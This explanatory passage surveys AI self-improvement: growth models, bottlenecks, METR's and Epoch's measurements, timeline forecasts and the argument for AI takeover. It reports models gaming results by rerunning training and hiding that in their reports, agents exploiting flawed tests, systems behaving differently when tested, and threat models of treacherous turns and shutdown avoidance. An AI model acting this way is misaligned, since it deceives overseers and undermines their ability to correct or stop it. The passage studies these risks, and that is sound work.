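Intelligence has no agreed scale, so it may be unclear what "10% more" means. Chalmers replied that the argument requires only some ability that helps build better AI and brings improvements in other abilities as it grows. He also acknowledged that a disaster or a deliberate decision could stop the process. His argument is about how far AI could improve, not how quickly.

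### Three loops

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could improve AI, and compare each with a way in which human abilities grew.

AI can improve its own code and hardware, a process that has been compared with genetic evolution. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best, has found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that makes up much of the computation in running AI. It has also improved chip circuits. An AI's code can change in minutes, far faster than human genes, so self-improvement could matter much more for AI than genetic evolution did for people in recent millennia.

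AI can also produce better data for later models to learn from, much as human culture passes on books and tools. A model that thinks about a problem for a long time may reach an answer it couldn't have given immediately. Developers can train the next model on that answer, so that it starts where the last one finished. AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, became superhuman this way. It searched for good moves while playing against itself, then learned to make those moves with less searching.

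The third loop is a better division of labor. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had spent his days growing food. If specialized AIs do a job with less computing power, their operators can use the freed computing power to run more AIs, which can specialize further. This differs from adding agents to a team with a fixed budget, where the burden of coordination eventually outweighs the benefit. Many of today's agents are copies of one model and barely specialize, so this loop may be weak.

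The loops run at very different speeds. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, while training a new model takes months and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Most analyses of a fast intelligence explosion therefore consider software alone and assume the number of chips stays fixed. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), some systems have improved how they make later improvements, but so far only in limited settings, and their progress has not reliably accelerated.

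### A model of the software loop

Economists often describe research with an equation based on work by Charles Jones in 1995. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, applies it to AI:

Growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of software, for example the amount of research a fixed set of chips can do. R is the research input, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ determines how much progress speeds up when research input increases. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace, because researchers duplicate one another's work. β determines how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the pace of progress for a given amount of research.

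If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of only about 46 months (6 + 5.2 + 4.5 and so on), so in the model, software becomes infinitely good within four years. If λ is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and growth continues but keeps slowing.

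| Time in months | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second doubling | 5.2 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 | 6 | 10.4 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 | 6 | 20.9 |
| All ten doublings | 35 | 60 | 121 |

Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold. That takes about three years in the accelerating case and ten in the slowing case, so AI could improve greatly even if progress slows.

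The ratio λ/β determines whether growth accelerates, but the pace depends on the difference between λ and β, so a ratio slightly above 1 does not imply a sudden jump. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. Growth in the model then reaches infinity after about seven and a half years.

### What would cut the curve off

No real quantity of this kind becomes infinite. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish one improvement before the improved system can start on the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time each improvement takes the "generation time." If it is at least three months, no more than 16 generations can occur in four years, and 16 finite improvements cannot add up to infinity, however large they are. Growth can reach infinity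 in a finite time only if the generation time falls toward zero fast enough.

Training a leading model can now take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient training would also help. But training and experiments would probably still take some minimum amount of time.

Ord therefore expects an explosion to go through several phases. AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth may become exponential again, but much faster. Eventually it levels off as the system approaches some ceiling.

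The model does not specify where that ceiling is. It might come from the physics of silicon chips, the best possible neural network, the available training data or the available energy. It might also be well below the limits of intelligence itself, so an AI that had stopped improving might still be far from a perfect reasoner.

### Data, money and energy

Developers may run out of good human text to train on later this decade. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. AI can also generate its own training data. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer and developers can train on the correct ones. Training repeatedly on unchecked output can make a model worse, and in biology, checking an answer may take a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. AI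 research is closer to programming, because an AI can change a training method and measure the result. A shortage of text may therefore hold back other abilities more than AI's ability to improve AI.

Spending cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for long. In ten years, a $1 billion budget would become $9.5 trillion, almost a third of current annual US economic output. Sales of AI services could pay for some of this growth, though investors now provide most of the money. Energy, chip factories and the links between chips would also have to keep up. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still increase effective compute.

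That reply assumes that algorithms would improve as quickly without larger computers. They might not, because some algorithms provide their full benefit only at large scale. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little.

### Experiments that need scarce computing power

Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing AI methods takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Millions of AIs doing research would have to share the same chips.

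*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the possibility of an explosion depends heavily on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. If it can replace them easily, an explosion requires λ to exceed β, as before. If it can't, adding AI researchers soon achieves almost nothing, and an explosion would require each discovery to make the next one easier. But if discoveries worked that way, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, and they have not done so.

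Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback loop could still overcome diminishing returns. According to a summary of their paper, better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. This helps if small experiments remain informative, but much less if experiments have to grow with the models. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% of the computing power of a full training run. Developers who find a better algorithm will probably use it to train a more capable model with the same computing power. The next experiment will again need 1% of that computing power, so they can't run more experiments than before.

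Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out an intelligence explosion from software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way, but researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might make such predictions more reliable.

### Research tasks that AI cannot do

A few research tasks that only people can do might also hold up the rest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a set of tasks that can only partly replace one another. In this model, AI that can do half the tasks raises total research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. AI that can do 90% of them raises the limit to about 370-fold. Progress can therefore accelerate without research ever becoming fully automatic,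 but only if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking quickly.

### Ideas that become harder to find

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that many fields need more and more research to maintain the same rate of progress. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. AI researchers have probably already made some of the easiest discoveries in their field too.

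Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers are much easier to add than human ones. A company could start 18 times as many copies within hours if it took computing power from other work, or within weeks if it had to install more chips. At recent rates, effective compute also grows 18-fold in little more than a year. This argument covers only the thinking part of research, since the extra copies would still have to wait for experiments.

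In the growth model, progress stays steady when extra research exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and λ/β is then the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research. Over about forty years, Moore's law brought some 20 doublings while research effort doubled only about four times, so the ratio is about 5, well above 1. The research input includes spending on equipment as well as researchers, so the ratio for researchers alone would be lower. Even so, ideas can become much harder to find without ruling out an explosion, which depends on whether each discovery adds enough research capacity to produce the next one.

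### Human concepts and superhuman tests

If AI trained on human writing cannot form new concepts, as Lerchner suspects, it might have to learn more from direct contact with the world and test its new concepts in real experiments, which could limit progress to the ordinary speed of science. Genewein and colleagues reply that developers could train AI through interaction instead of text. The barrier would also matter less for improving AI than for discovering new physics, because most AI experiments run on computers.

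A loop also needs a way to tell whether a new system is better. Tests with known answers become too easy, and people may be unable to judge superhuman answers to harder questions. An AI that optimizes for a flawed test may learn to exploit the flaw, as the cheating agents in Vaid's experiments did. If developers use those results to build the next model, they may improve its ability to exploit the test instead of the ability the test was meant to measure.

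Developers could let AIs write tests for each other or compete in games, where a stronger opponent always provides a harder test. They could also measure success on open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but these give slow and uncertain feedback. Parts of AI research have a simpler test, such as whether a program trains the same model at lower cost. AI could therefore keep making AI training more efficient while progress in judgment or long-term planning stalled. Such a system might become superhuman at designing algorithms without becoming superhuman at everything else.

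Governments or companies could also slow the loop deliberately.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on growth assumptions its supporters have not justified. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which Chalmers's assumption of proportional gains does not provide. He cites bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas as reasons to doubt that an explosion will happen. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only roughly linear gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

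In the chess example, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead to 100 to 1. Ord observes that chess computers have improved linearly in Elo points but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, so linear growth in Elo points alone does not show that progress has been slow.

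The same point weakens the case for an explosion. S in the growth model measures how efficiently AI does research, not how intelligent it is. Ord calls rapid growth in S a "labour explosion" because it supplies more workers of about the same ability. A thousandfold rise in S might bring a much smaller rise in what the best AI can do. Thorstad is right that Good's argument does not establish an explosion, since whether one happens depends on how large the gains are, but his objection does not show that they are too small.

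### Estimates of λ/β

Researchers estimate λ/β by comparing past progress with the amount of research behind it. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but only one of the three 90% intervals excludes values below 1. The averages across the areas are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which would make each doubling take about 76% as long as the last.

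Such estimates could be too high, because computing power grew rapidly in the same period and may have caused some of the progress. They could also be too low, because they mostly leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, which is only a rough measure of the work done.

Tadepalli objects to treating research as a single quantity, because this would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore requires AI both to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and to learn new ones. The tasks that still needed humans would limit progress if AI only became more efficient, and if it only learned new tasks, it would have to spread the same computing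 power over more of them.

Each condition holds only if its own version of λ/β exceeds 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for new tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, which leave out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have become more efficient, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect vary widely. They assume that research input triples each year, so λ/β is 1 if algorithms also become three times as efficient each year. One study of small models estimated a 1.5-fold yearly gain in initial training, which would give a ratio of about 0.4. Another estimated a tenfold yearly gain across every stage of development, which would give about 2.1.

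## How close is AI to improving itself, and how fast would the change be?

AI already speeds up building better AI, but it cannot yet do that work alone. In November 2026, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of help from AI. A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI found that leading models could not match a training method that people had recently invented.

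### METR's study of Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to Anthropic's internal records from August 12 to October 29. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed some fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the records covered unreleased models but that METR did not ask to try these models itself.

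The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the team settled on about twice the old pace for well-specified tasks, and said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Progress on work that is harder to grade may have been slower.

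METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. For example, if the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI supplied about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2.

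Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but have to trust METR about its causes.

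Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speedup at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the study, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. The benchmark data alone cannot show whether it has, because the confidence interval extends well below 2.

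### Why twice the progress takes much more than twice the work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' output far more than twofold. She starts from the premise that progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three.

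Second, better algorithms require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of the work. Tripling the pace then takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for uncertainty about AI's share and estimates that it would take four to nine times as much. She raises this to perhaps ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

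In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This agrees with Cotra's figure but supports it only weakly, since the staff voted with emoji reactions and METR's 2025 trial had shown that developers judge their own speedup badly. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a more objective measure, the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged each day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

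Cotra's result also depends on giving work and experiments equal weight. If work had two-thirds of the weight, a threefold speedup in algorithms would need only about five times as much work.

### Other explanations for the speedup

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist reads Anthropic's trend differently. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by a similar factor.

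If this explanation is right, Anthropic's progress should now continue at a steady, higher rate, whereas progress driven by AI itself should keep accelerating. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely than a brief jump, but both explanations predict that. A further rise in the rate during 2027 would be much better evidence that AI is driving the progress. METR may have based its 80% guess on data that already answers nostalgebraist's objection, but outsiders can't check.

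In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd had earlier considered whether the acceleration was a one-time gain from larger models. Anthropic's Mythos model costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times larger. Such a jump brings forward progress that would have come later, and developers cannot repeat it at the same rate. Because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, size alone probably does not explain the whole year's acceleration.

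### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether AI can carry out a whole research project. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each and no internet access. Each had to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper describing that method.

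Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared results after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from older methods that Sol copied. Fable 5's method produced no gain.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Someone would have to check every result before using it, which removes part of the benefit of automating the research.

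Epoch also tried newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training. They still fell short of the human result, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. InnovationEval has so far compared AI with only one human invention. Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

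### How both findings can be true

METR studied people working with AI, while Epoch tested AI alone. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. AI can provide this benefit without having any good ideas. Suppose a researcher needs one day to choose an experiment and four to program it. If AI cuts the programming to half a day, the researcher can prepare more than three times as many experiments.

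People can also discard misleading results before they affect the next model. Anthropic's staff had stronger internal models than the ones Epoch tested, but METR likewise concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that researchers did report "signs of life".

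The two studies therefore measure different stages of the same process. AI has become very useful for the parts of research that people can specify and check. People still have to choose what to try and judge honestly whether it worked, and progress could keep accelerating for some time before AI takes over those parts too.

### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI also measures progress by the kind of job a system can do. In October 2025, it set goals of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern can carry out a defined project, but someone else usually chooses the project and checks the result.

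OpenAI also rates its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for self-improvement. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, "High" means the model helps researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", requires fully automated AI research. A model reaches it either by being a superhuman research agent or by producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

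The "High" rating therefore measures how much a model helps individual researchers, not how much faster OpenAI's models improve, which also depends on computing power for experiments. Only the speed test for "Critical" resembles what METR measured at Anthropic, and it requires a fivefold speedup instead of a twofold one.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, divides the path to superintelligence into milestones. The first is the automated coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The later milestone is harder because it includes research judgment, such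 as choosing which experiments to run.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full coding automation, then superintelligence | Both during 2027 |
| February 2026 | Full coding automation | 2029 (Kokotajlo); early 2030s (Eli Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo); January 2029 (Brendan Halstead); January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (all authors) |

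The first row describes the group's scenario *AI 2027*, and the next two rows give median forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events. It found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to 75%. For example, the scenario predicted a best score of 85% on a software benchmark by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's year-long move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Expected slowdowns in the growth of computing power and hiring would push it back by up to another year.

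By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. It also included a simple method for estimating when an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival in May 2028. If the starting speedup were only 1.2, near the top of what METR measured in its second trial of developers, the date would be about a year later. Kokotajlo's overall forecast was earlier because it also drew on other methods.

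METR's study changed the forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the original scenario. Even in their most aggressive model, such a speedup by November had less than a 4% chance. They now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and each sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

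Several of their methods give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The earliest date comes from a model that assumes METR's figure of 1.7 is correct, and others extrapolate Anthropic's own figures on how much research it has automated or how much faster its staff feel they work. If the recent speedup came mainly from reasoning training, many of these dates would be too early. In February the group had found that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario predicted. Either AI's contribution has grown very quickly since then, or estimates of it are still unreliable.

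All these forecasts estimate how soon the technology could arrive if no company or government deliberately slows development. The authors want an industry-wide pause, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its work.

### Slower forecasts

Some forecasters expect the change to take decades. In April 2025 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of the AI company Mechanize, argued that AGI was still about 30 years away. They thought each major new ability had needed a large increase in computing power, and that such increases could not continue at the same rate. They also doubted that software research alone could produce an intelligence explosion. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform the economy over decades because organizations are slow to change how they work, however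 capable the technology is.

Both forecasts came before the acceleration METR reports. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument has become harder to defend, because Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. But computing power kept growing during that year, so the result does not show what would happen if growth stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about use rather than invention, so faster progress inside one company does little to refute it. A superhuman AI researcher could exist for years before most hospitals or factories worked differently.

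Researchers close to the field have also made more cautious forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Before METR's study, Lifland gave a 10% chance that even the automated coder would arrive after October 2070. That 10% reflects the possibility that current methods will stall before AI learns the last few parts of the job.

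### Months, years or decades

In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected about a year between full coding automation and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, superintelligence could arrive within a year. Very fast transitions are less likely in the AI Futures Project's August model than in its earlier version, because the August model includes the time needed to train each new AI system.

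Existing institutions give a rough idea of what people could do in the time available. METR needed 11 weeks to study one company. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from a proposal in 2021 to law in 2024. A university degree usually takes three or four years, and a child takes about twenty to grow up.

| | Six months | Five years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Two studies like METR's, one after the other | About twenty such studies, with time to improve the methods | Long-term studies of AI's effects on people |
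| Law | Existing laws and emergency orders | One major new law, with little time to correct it | Several rounds of law and revision |
| Retraining | Short courses | One degree or apprenticeship | More than one new career |
| New generation | None | Today's teenagers reach adulthood | People who grew up with advanced AI hold office and run laboratories |

Testing fits most easily into a short transition, but it also falls behind fastest. At twice its old pace, Anthropic makes as much progress during an 11-week study as it used to make in about 22 weeks. At ten times the old pace, it would make about two years' worth, and the evaluators would report on models the company had already replaced. If the transition took only months, people would depend mostly on tests, laws and emergency powers prepared beforehand.

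A transition lasting a few years would give legislators time to respond to early accidents, and voters time to replace those legislators. Retraining would help workers less than one might expect from the time available, because AI might learn a new occupation before they had finished the course. Only a transition lasting decades would leave time for children enhanced through embryo selection to become researchers, or for a generation to form its own views about how much to delegate to machines.

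Extra time helps only if people use it to prepare. In a joint statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, signatories including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. A slow transition could therefore pass with little preparation if nobody saw a reason to act early.

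Some parts of the change could also happen faster than others. AI might improve its own software within months, while robots, power stations and chip factories could take years to build. People would then have longer to adapt their jobs and cities than to decide who controls the most capable systems.

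## Why might people lose control to far more intelligent machines?

I. J. Good's hopes for an intelligence explosion depended on the first ultraintelligent machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article in Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition. They also tend to omit the opening claim of Good's paper, that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

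People cannot easily rely on a far more intelligent machine to teach them how to control it, because this works only if the machine is already willing to help them. An unwilling machine could give bad advice, and people who understood less than the machine might not notice.

Good (1962) had already considered that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one to replace it, and suggested that people could let it improve itself instead. He wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Alan Turing had predicted in 1951 that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). By 1998 Good had come to agree, writing in an autobiographical note that he suspected the word "survival" in his opening claim should be "extinction", because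 international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover.

### The takeover argument

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto on the risk of an AI takeover. He helped invent the standard way of training AI from human feedback, and he sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, also quotes his view that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

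The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. People build machines far more intelligent than themselves.
2. These machines pursue aims and make plans to achieve them.
3. Training does not reliably produce the aims that developers intended.
4. Most aims give a machine a reason to gain power and avoid being stopped.
5. A large advantage in intelligence lets the machine succeed.

Bostrom's 2014 book gives the best-known version of this argument. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final aim, so a machine would not become kind just by becoming smarter. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise stop it, and acts against them once it is strong. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites his warning that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent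 people from replacing it or changing its preferences. People would therefore have to get its aims right before switching it on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a more extreme conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, mostly as a side effect of using the Earth's matter and energy for its own purposes. Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would survive the first serious failure in this case.

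In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a more cautious case that requires neither a sudden leap in ability nor all-round superintelligence. He considers systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what they could do with power over people. This definition avoids one objection to the first premise, that "superintelligence" is too vague to be possible or impossible.

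### Would the machines have aims?

Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that there would be no strong reason to build planning systems of this kind, because collections of narrow tools might do the same work. Drexler proposed such a collection, which he called AI services, but the objection is much weaker now that companies sell agents.

Another objection is that trained systems may not pursue a single goal. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training gives a mind many separate preferences that are active in different situations. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked a small group of people to rank animals, people, organizations and AI models. They tended to rate the ones they considered more intelligent as less consistent in pursuing goals. An AI with many preferences might want some power but also care about its users, its instructions and finishing its current task.

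Mixed motives don't rule out a takeover, since people have them too and some people have seized countries. A takeover requires a system to follow one plan for long enough, and developers train agents to persist with tasks that take days. Mixed motives are a better argument against Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips. People might well survive a takeover if some of the AI's preferences favored them, but they would still have lost control.

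### Does training produce the intended aims?

Developers train a modern AI model by scoring its behavior and adjusting its internal settings until the score rises, rather than by writing an aim into it. Several aims can produce the same score. The model's aim might be to help the user, to please whoever grades its answers, or to look helpful until people trust it with more. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, both warned about this alignment problem.

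Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but people came to want things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sweet food and sex. Calorie-free sweeteners and contraception now let people satisfy those wants without leaving more descendants.

The comparison has a weakness, because evolution had no designer, while developers choose the training data, test the results and correct what they dislike. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that training strongly against visible attempts to gain power would do much to prevent such behaviour. He gave only a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still looked attractive to use.

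But developers can correct only the behavior they can see. Christiano warns that AI systems can recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He also thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He hopes AI itself will find a solution while it is becoming superintelligent. This resembles Good's condition, since the AI would have to be trustworthy enough to explain how to make its successors trustworthy.

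A superintelligence would probably understand what people want, but Carlsmith argues that understanding an aim does not make a system adopt it. If engineers build a program to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, even after it learns that people usually try to win. Carlsmith's point is a reply to sceptics who ask how a superintelligence could fail to understand what people want, an argument that *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists with many others.

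### Why would a machine seek power?

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, argues that people evolved the desire to control resources and influence others because it helped them survive. He sees no reason to build such drives into AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long made a similar objection. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) separates ordinary AI safety from predictions of doom.

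The takeover argument does not depend on such a drive, however. An AI that has to manage an investment fund for ten years will fail if somebody switches it off in the second year, so it has a reason to stay on whether or not it values money or survival in themselves. Extra computers, allies and information would also help it manage the fund.

Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim in 2021 for simplified environments. Suppose an AI can end up in any of ten final states, one of which is being switched off. If its preferences are random, its favorite will be one of the other nine 90% of the time, so it will usually avoid being switched off. The result depends on counting all possible preferences equally, but developers do not choose preferences at random, and they can reward an AI for accepting shutdown.

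Seeking power also has drawbacks. An AI whose goal is to translate a letter would gain little from more power, and one that predicts people will catch it may do better by cooperating. An AI has the strongest reason to seek power when it has long-term aims and a good chance of success. Unfortunately, the most valuable uses of AI, such as running a company or a research program, require long-term planning and a lot of freedom to act.

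### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Some writers support Bostrom's point that humans owe their dominance to their brains by citing chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on people. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Human power also depends on culture and technology, and a person alone and without education might do worse in the wild than a chimpanzee.

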